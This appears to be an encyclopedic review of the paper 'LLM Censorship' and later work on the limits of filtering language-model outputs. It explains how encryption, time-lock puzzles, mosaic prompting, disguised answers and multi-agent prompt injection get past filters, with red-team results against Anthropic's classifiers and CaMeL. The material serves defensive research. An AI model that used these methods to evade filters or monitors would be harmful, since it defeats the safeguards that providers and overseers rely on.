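# Responses to "LLM Censorship", the paper by Glukhov, Papyan and colleagues on the limits of filtering AI outputs

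## The 2023 paper and its revision for ICML 2024

A large language model (LLM) is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that writes text in response to a written request, or prompt. Companies that offer LLMs want to keep certain text from their users, such as working malware or directions for making a chemical weapon. In July 2023 David Glukhov, Ilia Shumailov, Yarin Gal, Nicolas Papernot and Vardan Papyan posted a preprint, "LLM Censorship: A Machine Learning Challenge or a Computer Security Problem?", arguing that no filter around a model can reliably block such text. They use "censorship" to mean a provider checking prompts or answers against its own rules, not censorship by governments. A year later they published a revised version under a new title at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as a position paper, a paper whose main purpose is to argue for a view.

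The group combined machine learning and computer security, and the argument draws on both. Glukhov, the lead author, is a doctoral student at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research centre. Papernot and Papyan, a mathematician with a cross-appointment in computer science, supervise Glukhov. Shumailov did a PhD at Cambridge under the security researcher Ross Anderson and later joined Gal's machine-learning group at Oxford.

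By 2023 providers had two layers of defence. One was safety training, in which developers adjust the model to refuse harmful requests, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Users kept finding jailbreaks, prompts that got the model to produce forbidden content anyway. The other layer was outside the model. OpenAI had trained a separate moderation model to recognise 11 kinds of undesirable text, and the NeMo Guardrails toolkit used an additional LLM to screen inputs and outputs. Because models could not be trusted to regulate their own outputs, an outside check looked more reliable, as Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) explain in *Position*. Other researchers had already bypassed such filters. Glukhov and colleagues wanted to know whether a better filter would fix those failures, and they concluded that the failures were special cases of a general limit.

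### What counts as censorship

The definition is short. Let Σ be the set of tokens (words and pieces of words) that a model works with, and Σ* the set of all strings that anyone could build from them. The provider's rules pick out a set P of permissible strings inside Σ*. A censorship mechanism is then a function f that acts on a string x:

f(x) = x if x is in P; otherwise f(x) = x′, where x′ is some other string that is in P.

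The substitute x′ might be a stock refusal such as "I am unable to answer". A provider can run one such function on prompts and another on answers, each with its own P.

Written this way, the function itself is trivial. The difficulty is in determining whether x belongs to P, and the paper is about whether anyone can do that. The definition also limits the filter to one string at a time, with no information about who is asking or what the same person asked earlier. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out some real defences. They do not cover methods that read a model's internal activity, because they consider these to be learned detectors that can hardly come with guarantees. They also do not cover "global" filters, which assess the prompt and the answer together. They expect two of their three objections to apply to global filters as well, but concede that their strictest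 result, which concerns filters that see only the output, would not.

Rules for membership in P are either syntactic or semantic. A syntactic rule concerns the form of a text, for example that it must not contain an ethnic slur. Software can check such a rule quickly but misses misspelled slurs, which are just as offensive. A semantic rule concerns what the text means or would do, for example that it must not tell the reader how to carry out a harmful act. Providers mostly care about meaning, so most of the filters they had built were semantic and used one language model to judge the text of another.

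"LLM Censorship" makes two arguments against semantic filters alone. The first is that no filter can sort harmful code from harmless code without error, because predicting what an arbitrary program will do is an undecidable problem, a yes-or-no question that no algorithm answers correctly in every case. The second is that a model that follows instructions well can encrypt its answer or apply another invertible transformation, and a filter without the key cannot tell a forbidden text from an innocent one. A third argument, which also applies to syntactic filters, concerns what the paper calls mosaic prompting, in which a user combines individually permitted answers into something forbidden.

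### Templates and access control

The appendices of both versions also contain a constructive proposal that commentary on the paper tends to overlook. Because a syntactic rule can be made as strict as one likes, Glukhov and colleagues suggest listing every permitted text, rather than listing what a text may not contain, as most word filters do.

They call the entries on such a list prompt templates. A template is a sequence of fixed words and variable slots, and each slot points to content stored elsewhere in the system. Their example is an assistant that handles someone's email. The owner's requests must fit one of a fixed set of templates, such as "Help me draft an email to [Recipient] regarding [Subject]". Incoming mail reaches the rest of the system only as one of a set of approved summaries, such as that a sender requests a meeting on a certain date about a certain topic, or that an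 invoice is due on a certain day. A language model may read the original message, but only to choose the template that fits best.

Suppose a stranger's email contains a hidden line telling the assistant to forward the owner's files. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it works because language models do not reliably distinguish the data they are reading from the instructions they should obey. With templates, no approved summary expresses the hidden line, so the parts of the system that can send mail never receive it. An attacker might still write an instruction into a slot, such as the subject of a meeting. The 2024 version reduces this risk by also restricting the slots to a permitted set of values, which ordinary software, rather than a language model, checks and fills in.

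The provider gets a list of templates short enough for people to inspect in full. Encryption is no longer much of a threat, because an encrypted forbidden answer is very unlikely to match an approved template. But prompts need templates too. Glukhov and colleagues show that if users can instruct the model freely, even two permitted answers are enough to leak a forbidden text one bit at a time. If prompts and answers both follow templates and the answers involve no randomness, the provider could replace the model with a lookup table, which the researchers acknowledge would be far less useful than existing models. Even then, checking every combination of permitted exchanges could be impractical.

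Templates are one part of a larger design, which the authors adapt from access control, the branch of security that governs who may read or change what. Two models from the 1970s supply the rules. The Bell-LaPadula model of 1973 protects secrets: nobody may read material above their clearance or pass material down to people with less. The Biba model of 1977 turns these rules upside down in order to protect integrity, so that untrustworthy data cannot contaminate trustworthy data. Glukhov and colleagues mostly follow Biba. They divide a system into subjects (users and models), tools (a code interpreter, an email service, and models again, since one model can call another) and objects (files), and they give each a security level. Four rules then apply:

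- A tool carries out instructions only from subjects at its own level or higher.
- A subject may request data only from objects at its own level or higher, and may call only tools at its own level. Tools, too, may read only from their own level or higher.
- Subjects and tools may alter only objects at their own level or lower.
- A subject may create new tools and objects only at its own level or lower.

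Information therefore flows downward only, and nothing that an outsider wrote can reach a tool that acts for the owner. (For anyone who would rather protect secrets, both versions offer a variant in which subjects read from "the same security level or higher". That is the integrity rule over again. Bell-LaPadula has "or lower", so this looks like a slip.)

In the email assistant, the owner and the sending tool would sit at a high level and a stranger's message at a low one. A model working for the owner could not read the message, and a model that had read it could not send anything. This would be secure but useless for an email assistant. Glukhov, Papyan and colleagues see a proper use for censorship here, in which a verifiable filter, such as a list of templates, lets an approved summary of the message through to the higher level. They note that this would fit well with the programmer Simon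 Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, an earlier proposal for assistants that can withstand prompt injection.

This design is sensible, but it addresses a different danger from the one that makes the paper urgent. Levels and templates protect the owner of an assistant from strangers. They do little about an owner who wants help making a weapon, unless the provider restricts a general-purpose chatbot to a fixed set of options. Glukhov, Papyan and colleagues come close to admitting this when they write that they concentrate on the integrity of information as the more practical concern in most settings, and that syntactic methods could show promise against attacks on tools and data even where they cannot guarantee that an answer is harmless.

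### From preprint to position paper

ICML's track for position papers, introduced in 2024, shaped the second version. Wagstaff (2023), in *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers*, told authors that reviewers would judge entries primarily on whether they offered "a compelling perspective" that deserved more exposure, while holding them to the conference's usual standards of evidence and citation. Acceptance therefore means that reviewers found the view well argued and worth discussing, but it is weaker evidence that the proofs are correct than acceptance by a theory conference would be. The paper was presented as a poster and runs to 21 pages in the proceedings.

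In the 2023 title, Glukhov and colleagues asked whether censorship is a machine learning challenge or a computer security problem. They answered unequivocally in the text that it is a security problem and that security-based methods should replace the machine learning approach. The new title, "Position: Fundamental Limitations of LLM Censorship Necessitate New Approaches", drops the choice between the two fields. In a box near the front of the revision, they state that current approaches are "fundamentally flawed" and that research must find new ones that let providers enforce safety and security policies. In the abstract, they call for the field to re-examine the goals of censorship as well as its techniques, and they present syntactic censorship, which the 2023 abstract did not mention, as "an initial attempt" at an answer.

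It is debatable how far Glukhov and colleagues changed their position. The three objections are the same, and in the 2024 conclusion they still fault researchers for "treating this as an ML problem", but their reason is more exact. They now argue that trying to *guarantee* semantic censorship can be futile, and that a more intelligent or more robust detector would not remove the obstacle, instead of ruling on which discipline the subject belongs to. A reader can accept that and still build detectors for purposes that need no guarantee. They made this point outright in 2023, when they granted that machine-learned detection can make life harder for attackers, but that sentence is missing from the corresponding passage in 2024.

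Much of the new material emphasises the severity of the risks. Glukhov, Papyan and colleagues point to models that could reveal information threatening national security, and argue that risks this serious make it imperative to develop mechanisms that can guarantee safety. They ask researchers to identify the settings in which a deployed model must be able to enforce a given policy, to bound what attackers can do, and to consider restricting how freely models follow program-like instructions. They also criticise providers who keep the details of their filters secret, citing Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a defence should work even when the enemy knows how it operates. The preprint had described encryption attacks without running one, but a new appendix includes a small demonstration in which GPT-4-turbo, then one of OpenAI's most capable models, converses in a simple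 cipher.

In the preprint, Glukhov, Papyan and colleagues wrote that they believed they were the first to study the limits of LLM censorship explicitly. By 2024 other groups had published working attacks based on ciphers and on splitting up tasks, and the revised survey of related work drops the claim and treats those attacks as instances of the general limits. The revision also reverses the meaning of a sentence about mosaic prompting against software tools. The 2023 version said that a tool such as an email service might be able to combine harmless pieces into a harmful action, while the 2024 version says that the tool may not be able to. The later wording suits the constructive proposal better, since templates can protect a tool that cannot assemble the pieces.

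The most consequential addition is a limitations paragraph near the end, in which Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that they studied worst cases. Undecidability means that there are some texts no filter can classify, but attackers may have no reliable way to find or use them, so requiring everything to be verifiable may be "overly conservative". But they think attackers could reliably break defences with encryption or mosaic prompting. They add that it is still unclear whether the AI safety community wants guarantees or would accept empirical demonstrations of safety. If it would accept demonstrations, they suggest, their results would still be useful for designing attacks and informing policy.

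That paragraph is a larger concession than its placement suggests. It removes most of the undecidability argument's practical importance, although a boxed "key takeaway" earlier in the same version is still that no algorithm can universally determine whether a text is permissible. It also makes the boxed position conditional, so that existing filters are fundamentally flawed if they are meant to guarantee something. The proofs don't show how well filters make misuse rarer and more laborious, which can only be determined by measurement.

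### Early reception

Few published responses address the paper as a whole, and some that look independent come from its own authors. In December 2023 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit that publishes research summaries, carried one that refers to "researchers" in the third person and praises the study as a crucial step. The byline names a co-author, Shumailov (2023, *A Machine Learning Challenge or a Computer Security Problem?*). Papernot, another co-author, included censorship in the title of a workshop talk the following spring. ICML began making the reviews of accepted papers public only in 2025, so the referees' opinions are not available as a check.

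In the summary, Shumailov suggests that many semantic standards of harmlessness are ill-defined, because harm may depend more on what a person intends to do with information than on the information itself. If that is right, it is a problem for the paper's own definition as well as for the filters. The set P contains strings, and f takes only a string as input. Two people can ask for the same paragraph about toxic solvents, one to ventilate a workshop and the other to poison somebody, and no choice of P would allow the paragraph for one and block it for the other. On this view, a semantic filter would fail even with unlimited computing power and no encryption, because the person's intent is not in the text.

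At least one later citation is based only on the word "censorship". Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tested how seven models respond to politically sensitive prompts. They cite the ICML paper as part of the growing evidence that most commercial LLMs practise "some form of self-censorship". The ICML paper offers no such evidence. It did not survey commercial models for political refusals, and it defines censorship as the work of mechanisms other than the model, which excludes self-censorship. Yadav and colleagues use the word for refusals that suppress politically sensitive content, which is reasonable but refers to something different. The mistaken citation doesn't affect their experiments, but it is a reason to be careful about using citation counts to measure the paper's influence.

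Theorists are a more natural audience. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) examines whether any procedure can decide if a model's outputs comply with a policy. It lists the ICML version in its references, with a note giving the preprint's original title, along with Turing's 1937 paper on computable numbers and recent work on how much computation filtering requires.

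## What the impossibility proofs rule out

### Programs and Rice's theorem

The undecidability argument rests on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory that can run any algorithm. A machine's language, the set of inputs it accepts, describes what the machine does. Rice proved that no algorithm can determine from an arbitrary machine's specification whether its language has a given property, unless every machine's language has that property or none does.

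No filter can always tell harmful programs from harmless ones. Suppose one could. For any program e, we could write a new program that runs e in isolation and then, if e finishes, deletes the user's files. The new program is harmful exactly when e finishes, so we could use the filter to determine whether e finishes. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program.

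Glukhov and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to models that write code. The provider chooses a set of permissible behaviours, and a program is permissible if its behaviour belongs to that set. By the theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide whether every program is permissible. Software can easily recognise whether a string describes a program, so a filter that sorted every string correctly would also sort every program correctly. The set P of permissible strings is therefore undecidable. The argument covers prompts as well as answers, because a user can give the model an algorithm to carry out.

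Glukhov and colleagues then concede that the result "does not technically apply" to real systems, in which prompts and answers have a maximum length and computers have limited memory. A machine with limited memory has a finite number of states, so it must eventually either stop or repeat itself, and an observer with enough time could find out which, though the time required may be absurd. Here they rely on experience with malware detection, where nobody has a reliable general method for working out what a program written to evade detection will do. That is good evidence that the problem is hard, but it isn't a proof. In the preprint, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) also said that the limitation "may not always have practical implications", but they dropped the remark a year later.

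The boxed "key takeaway" in the 2024 paper goes well beyond the theorem. It covers all text and mentions neither programs nor unlimited memory, although according to the paragraph just above it, the results "only imply undecidability for 'programs'". Some rules about meaning are decidable, such as a rule against false statements about the addition of whole numbers, because an algorithm for settling such statements has existed since 1929.

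### Disguised answers

The encryption argument is the more serious of the two because it holds for texts of limited length. It needs two premises. The first is a requirement that Glukhov and colleagues call invariance. If a text x is forbidden and g is an invertible transformation, then g(x) must also be forbidden when the user who receives it knows how to undo g. For example, an encrypted virus must be forbidden if the user has the key. The second premise assumes that a user can describe any transformation g to the model, which will then return g(x) where it would otherwise have returned x.

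The theorem is that the permissible set P must then be either empty or all of Σⁿ, the set of all strings of at most n tokens.

Four strings can illustrate the proof. Let A be a bread recipe and B a weather report, both permitted, and let C be a virus and D a recipe for poison, both forbidden. Let g be the transformation that swaps A with C and B with D. A user asks for the virus and tells the model to apply g, so the model sends the bread recipe. The filter receives A, which could be an answer to a question about bread or a disguised C. If the user knows the swap, the invariance requirement makes A forbidden. The same reasoning makes B forbidden, so no string is permitted. A single forbidden string would be enough for this result, because for each permitted string, some transformation swaps it with the forbidden one. The only other way to satisfy the requirement is to forbid nothing.

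Invariance applies when the user *knows* how to undo g. In the proof, Glukhov and colleagues write that the user "may know" how, and conclude that the output must be blocked. That conclusion needs a further premise, that a filter must never pass a text that could be a leak to some possible recipient. With that premise, the theorem correctly establishes that a filter that tolerates no leak to anyone, whatever key they might hold, has to block everything. Suppose that a million people receive the bread recipe and ten of them have arranged the swap. A filter that passes all million recipes makes ten mistakes. The theorem would be equally true if the number were zero or half a million, so we can't infer from it how often real filters err.

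Anyone who makes the swap with a codebook in which A stands for C already has the text of C, and learns from the model only which of the listed texts was its answer. The theorem therefore puts even bread recipes under suspicion by relying on transformations that few attackers could use. Glukhov and colleagues accept that attackers usually do not know the permitted and forbidden outputs in advance and would need a general-purpose cipher instead. They note that standard cryptography would let a user and a model agree on a key in full view of the filter. But the output of an ordinary strong cipher looks like noise, so a provider could block whatever its filter cannot read, though this would also affect some people with legitimate uses for encoded text.

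The attack also has to get past any filter on prompts, since the user must tell the model which transformation to apply. The theorem does not cover prompt filters, so Glukhov and colleagues return to Rice's theorem for those. They argue that instructions for transforming a text are a kind of program, and that in general only running a program reveals what it does. Their argument about bounded texts therefore depends partly on Rice's theorem, which strictly needs unbounded machines. A cautious filter could also avoid having to predict what the instructions would produce by refusing any request to encode an answer. It would refuse some harmless requests and miss some cleverly worded ones, but such errors do not show that prompt filtering is impossible.

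The paper's own demonstration was mixed: weaker models failed to recognise the disguised output as dangerous, while stronger ones recognised it.

### When an exact guard exists

The most direct theoretical response is *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a November 2026 paper by Ahmed Amer and Darrell Long of Santa Clara University, with Loren Kinczel. It discusses the censorship paper by name and sets out when perfect filtering is possible. It defines a policy as a fixed set B of forbidden outputs, and a guard as any computable procedure that takes a prompt and an output and either blocks or passes the output. A guard is *sound* if it blocks everything forbidden, *permissive* if it passes everything permitted, and *exact* if it does both. A guard can be sound simply by blocking every output, or permissive by passing every output, so the interesting question is when it can be exact.

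Their main theorem is that, for a model that can emit any finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if B is decidable. If B is decidable, the algorithm that decides it is itself an exact guard. Conversely, if an exact guard exists, an algorithm can decide whether any string w is in B by searching through prompts and random seeds until the model produces w, then applying the guard to w. The search must eventually end because the model can produce every finite string.

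If B is undecidable, every guard gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs, because someone could correct finitely many mistakes with a list, and the corrected guard would decide B. Every sound guard must therefore block infinitely many permitted texts. Amer, Kinczel and Long credit Glukhov and colleagues with half of the main theorem for one class of policies, those about programs. The guard in Amer, Kinczel and Long's version receives the prompt along with the output, so their version also covers the "global" filters that the 2024 paper left out of its definition.

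The same authors caution that "infinitely many" is a count of strings and sets no minimum on the average error. For any probability distribution over outputs and any small positive number δ, some finite set of strings accounts for more than 1 − δ of the probability. A guard that passes the permitted members of that set and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden text through, and it blocks a permitted one with probability below δ. Such a guard exists for every policy, even an undecidable one, though no single algorithm could construct it in every case.

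However, attackers don't draw their outputs at random, so average error is not the only thing that matters. Amer, Kinczel and Long suppose that a fraction α of uses is hostile, that a hostile user gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and that each success causes a loss of at least λ. The expected loss per use is then at least ασλ, however rarely the guard errs in ordinary use. All three quantities have to be measured. The bound also holds for decidable policies, so it doesn't depend on Rice's theorem.

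For the policies that Amer, Kinczel and Long consider, an exact guard exists if outputs have a maximum length, because the set of forbidden outputs is then finite and an algorithm can look each one up. Glukhov and colleagues had proved in 2023 that filtering fails for such outputs, but Amer, Kinczel and Long explain that the two results concern different kinds of policy. Their own policy is a fixed set of strings, whereas in the censorship paper the status of a string depends on what the recipient can decode. In the four-string example, a table that lists A and B as permitted and C and D as forbidden is an exact guard for the fixed policy. It fails only when A becomes forbidden for some readers and not others. The encryption theorem therefore has more to do with a rule that no fixed list of strings can express than with the difficulty of computing an answer.

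Several narrower policies are also decidable. A filter can decide whether a program does something harmful within its first million steps by running it for that long and watching. If every program a model emits is guaranteed to finish within a number of steps that the filter can calculate from the program's text, the filter can run each one to the end and see whether it ever does anything harmful.

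The most useful exception concerns *monitors*, which watch a running program and can stop it before its next action. If the policy is a list of harmful actions, such as a particular command to a device, a monitor can enforce it exactly by stopping the program whenever its next action is on the list. This works even though no guard could have determined from the program's code whether it would ever take that action. The monitor must be able to observe and intercept every action. It does not help when the harmful act is delivering a text, such as a chatbot's explanation of how to make a poison, because the monitor must then judge the text, which is the original problem.

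### Filters with less time than the model

A problem can be solvable in principle and still take too long to solve. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) replaced undecidability with this kind of difficulty. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser is a co-author. A revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

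Their main tool is the time-lock puzzle, a message that anyone can open but only after a set amount of work. The classic design, from 1996, starts with two large primes p and q and their product n = pq. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n,

which means squaring a number r again and again, t times, and keeping only the remainder after division by n. Without knowing p and q, nobody has a known way to skip steps or share them among many computers. The maker of the puzzle does know them, and can replace the enormous exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). In a toy case with p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, ten squarings leave 16. The shortcut reduces the exponent from 1,024 to 24, and 2^24 also leaves 16.

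The theorem on prompt filters uses such puzzles to hide a request. A program that writes ordinary prompts makes random choices. An attacker can replace those choices with a puzzle that contains the request and has been processed to look random, and the resulting prompt reads like any other. A model built for the purpose recovers the puzzle from the wording, solves it and carries out the request. Ball and colleagues prove that a filter running significantly faster than the model cannot distinguish these prompts from ordinary ones.

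The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, along with one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. It applies only if the filter has much less computing time than the model, as most deployed filters do, and no access to the model's internals. Ordinary prompts must also be varied enough to hold a puzzle, and the filter must let nearly all of them through.

The result for output filters is stronger in one respect, because it holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. For any model, there is another that takes about as long to run and produces outputs that are harmful by some measure but that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones. However, the proof constructs this measure of harm together with the model. An output counts as harmful if it hides a puzzle whose solution is harmful, and solving the puzzle takes longer than either the model or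 the filter can run. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their example of the hard case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. The theorem fits that case better than it fits bomb-making instructions in plain English.

In the preprint, Ball and colleagues concede that their models behave "in a contrived and deliberately pathological manner". The conference version softens this to behaviour that "may seem contrived". They reply that an outside body that can't see inside the model needs a filter that works for every model, so a single counterexample is enough. That is a fair answer for a regulator who must vet unfamiliar systems, but it is less convincing for a provider that filters its own model and has no reason to build in a secret puzzle-solving mode.

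Ordinary models partly meet the proof's conditions, since many will decode a text on request. In small experiments, Ball and colleagues found that simple ciphers usually helped jailbreaks past two openly available filter models. They report that a follow-up group has used the same imbalance in computing effort between filter and model to jailbreak commercial chatbots. But the enciphered prompts in Ball and colleagues' own experiments were visibly odd, so they are not covered by the proof that a filter cannot tell enciphered prompts from ordinary ones.

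The preprint's survey of related work does not discuss the censorship paper, but the ICLR version compares the two papers at some length. Ball and colleagues say that both address the same problem, harmful outputs that a filter cannot recognise but a user can exploit. They see their main advance over the encryption argument as removing the need for a secret shared between the user and the model, because anyone willing to spend the time can open a time-lock. They also hide the harmful text inside innocent-looking text, which addresses the objection that encrypted answers look like noise.

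Another of their comparisons is less accurate. They describe the syntactic filters in the appendix of the censorship paper as attempts to detect suspicious-looking outputs, and claim to prove that no such filter works in the worst case. But Glukhov and colleagues proposed passing only pre-approved templates. A short list of templates lacks the variety the hiding method requires, so the new theorem does not refute that proposal.

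### Guaranteeing actions instead of text

If exact control is possible over actions but not over meaning, one response is to promise less about what a model writes and more about what it can do. The best-known such design is CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", which a Google DeepMind group including Shumailov published in 2025. It bears on the same question as the censorship paper but is not a reply to it. Like the access-control scheme Glukhov and colleagues had proposed, it protects AI agents (models that use tools on someone's behalf) from prompt injection.

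*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted material and extracts what the plan needs, such as an address from an email. Ordinary software runs the plan and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks those labels and allows or denies the call. A hidden instruction can change the value the quarantined model returns, but it cannot add a step to the plan.

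Much like the monitors that Amer, Kinczel and Long describe, these policies can prevent a bad action by stopping the program but cannot make a good one happen. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or escalated before the agent finishes. CaMeL has no natural way to express that rule, so they add a check of the whole plan before it runs.

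The guarantee also has gaps. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out that CaMeL has no general proof that its data tracking is sound, and they describe two leaks. In one, a plan changes a variable only if a secret condition is false. When the condition is true, the variable keeps its "public" label even though its unchanged value reveals the secret. They built an alternative with computer-checked proofs, and an agent written in it resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on a set of banking tasks.

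CaMeL consistently tests well on security but much less well on usefulness. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the original tests found that it stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, a standard test of hidden instructions, with "comparable task performance". Later measurements are less favourable. In an adapted rerun for *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for the rival. The adaptation may account for part of the difference. Garby and colleagues found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

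The most recent results are in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026), by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, who again include Shumailov. They tested systems in which one agent delegates work to others. Giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the success rate on a set of professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The tests had no security policies switched on, so the figures leave out the loss that Garby and colleagues measured.

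They also showed that the guarantee for single agents does not extend to groups. One agent can fetch a text that contains a hidden instruction and pass it on as part of a request. The next agent treats requests as trusted, so it puts the instruction into its own plan. The attack succeeds even though every agent has followed the rules. In a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent had its own CaMeL. All the remaining successful attacks worked this way. Peters-Gill and colleagues blocked them by making agents send instructions and data through separate channels. No attack in the test then succeeded, but performance on the professional tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

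## The case that filters need not be perfect

Security engineers rarely promise that a defence will hold against everyone. A safe's rating states how many minutes it can withstand a skilled attacker with tools, and the owner adds an alarm so that somebody arrives within that time. Companies that run general-purpose chatbots defend their filters similarly. They cannot approve every sentence in advance, as the designers of an email assistant might, so they try to make misuse require more effort and be easy to notice.

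Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have argued this most fully. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, use the "swiss-cheese" model of accident prevention, in which every layer has holes but an attacker must find a way through all of them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, concede at the outset that "no defenses are perfectly robust". They cite a textbook by Ross Anderson, Shumailov's doctoral supervisor, and a paper Papernot co-wrote, so they share a security tradition with the people who wrote the impossibility proofs. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), takes the same view of AI risk in general in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes, "We can never reduce risks to precisely zero", but says the right choices can make them very small. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026),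 the overview of safeguards is headed "Defense in depth across the model lifecycle".

Anthropic's researchers made their case without addressing "LLM Censorship". Cunningham and colleagues do not cite it in their main text, and Sharma and colleagues do not use it in setting out their problem. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* comes closest to a direct answer. In it, Amer, Kinczel and Long recommend that policies state which errors are acceptable.

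### What a ban adds to a filter

Suppose a filter blocks 95% of attempts to get a forbidden answer, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. The chance that twenty attempts all fail is 0.95^20, about 36%, so a person who tries twenty times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Now suppose the provider uses the same filter but closes the account after three blocks. The chance that the first three attempts all fail is 0.95^3, about 86%, so the person's chance of getting an answer falls to about 14%.

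The example assumes that the attacker cannot open new accounts. With seven accounts, the attacker has 21 attempts and a 66% chance of success, so the ban is useful only to the extent that new accounts are hard to get. The example also assumes that attempts are independent, but real attackers learn from each refusal, and anyone who finds a wording that works can use it again.

Whether a method of getting past the filter can be reused matters a great deal, because a complicated project takes many answers. At a 5% success rate, a person who needs ten answers should expect about 190 blocks and would use up more than sixty accounts. A single method that works for all ten questions avoids nearly all of those blocks and lost accounts. Security researchers call such a method a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic built its filters mainly to stop these.

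### Anthropic's classifiers

Sharma and colleagues begin with a "constitution", a list in plain English of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permits explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes thousands of examples based on the list, and the researchers use them to train two classifiers, which are filters that score text for harmfulness. One classifier reads the prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it. After every token, the second classifier estimates whether the full answer will be harmful, and it can stop the answer in mid-sentence. The researchers also train the prompt classifier to block requests to set up a code, which is the cautious response to the encryption attack.

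To test a prototype, they invited 405 people to a HackerOne bug-bounty programme and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The targets were ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, with a central estimate of 4,720. Nobody got answers to all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. When the graders required detail similar to the unguarded model's, nobody got more than six answers. But the prototype also refused a great many harmless requests.

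A later version was practical to use. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that it had not seen in training, compared with 14% for the model alone, and raised refusals on Anthropic's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. However, these figures come from automated tests, and the thousands of hours of human effort went into testing the earlier version, not the one with the small increase in refusals.

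Human testers later broke the design. Cunningham and colleagues built a version of the two-classifier system and had people attack it with eight questions. They counted a flaw as high-risk if one attack got answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The testers found 13 such flaws, including four that got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by their own estimate. Some attacks scattered a request through harmless material and had the model reassemble it. Others got the model to disguise its answer, for instance with innocent names for chemicals, so that it sometimes made sense only to a reader who had also seen the prompt.

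The disguised answers put the encryption argument of Glukhov and colleagues into practice, but they also make the model less accurate, a loss the theorem leaves out by assuming a perfect transformation. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the attacks to a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Someone trying to make a weapon who cannot check the answers would therefore get much less reliable help. As the researchers acknowledge, the gap between the two attacks suggests that somebody may find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

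Anthropic responded by having one classifier read the answer together with the prompt, as a "global" filter does. The researchers then put a small classifier in front of a larger one, so the larger one read only about a tenth of the traffic. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity while it writes. Anthropic made its filter stronger, without seeking a guarantee, by using two techniques that Glukhov and colleagues had left out of their definition.

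| System | Test queries | High-risk flaws | Flaws answering all eight questions | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading both | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

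Testers attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to find. The cost certainly fell. Robustness probably improved too, but this is less certain because the tests used different models, and the questions and payments changed along the way. At the first system's rate, testers would have found about four flaws on average in 198,000 queries, but about 12% of the time they would have found one or none by chance. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

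A footnote in the same paper qualifies one of the zeros in the table. Expert testers working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The paper also thanks the British and American government institutes for AI testing, and the research organisation FAR.AI, for attacking various versions, but gives none of their results. The hours the paper reports therefore come from a programme in which Anthropic chose the questions, the payments and the grading method.

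### Determined attackers

An average block rate covers all attackers, but the most skilled ones are the greatest threat to the provider. A filter that blocks 95% of attempts might stop nine attackers in ten every time and let the tenth through half the time. If the provider closed accounts after three blocked attempts, that tenth attacker would still have about an 88% chance of getting through. Thirty hours of work is also not much of an obstacle to an organised group, since one skilled person could do it in less than a week. If that person publishes the method, the next user needs no skill to get past the filter until the provider notices and retrains it.

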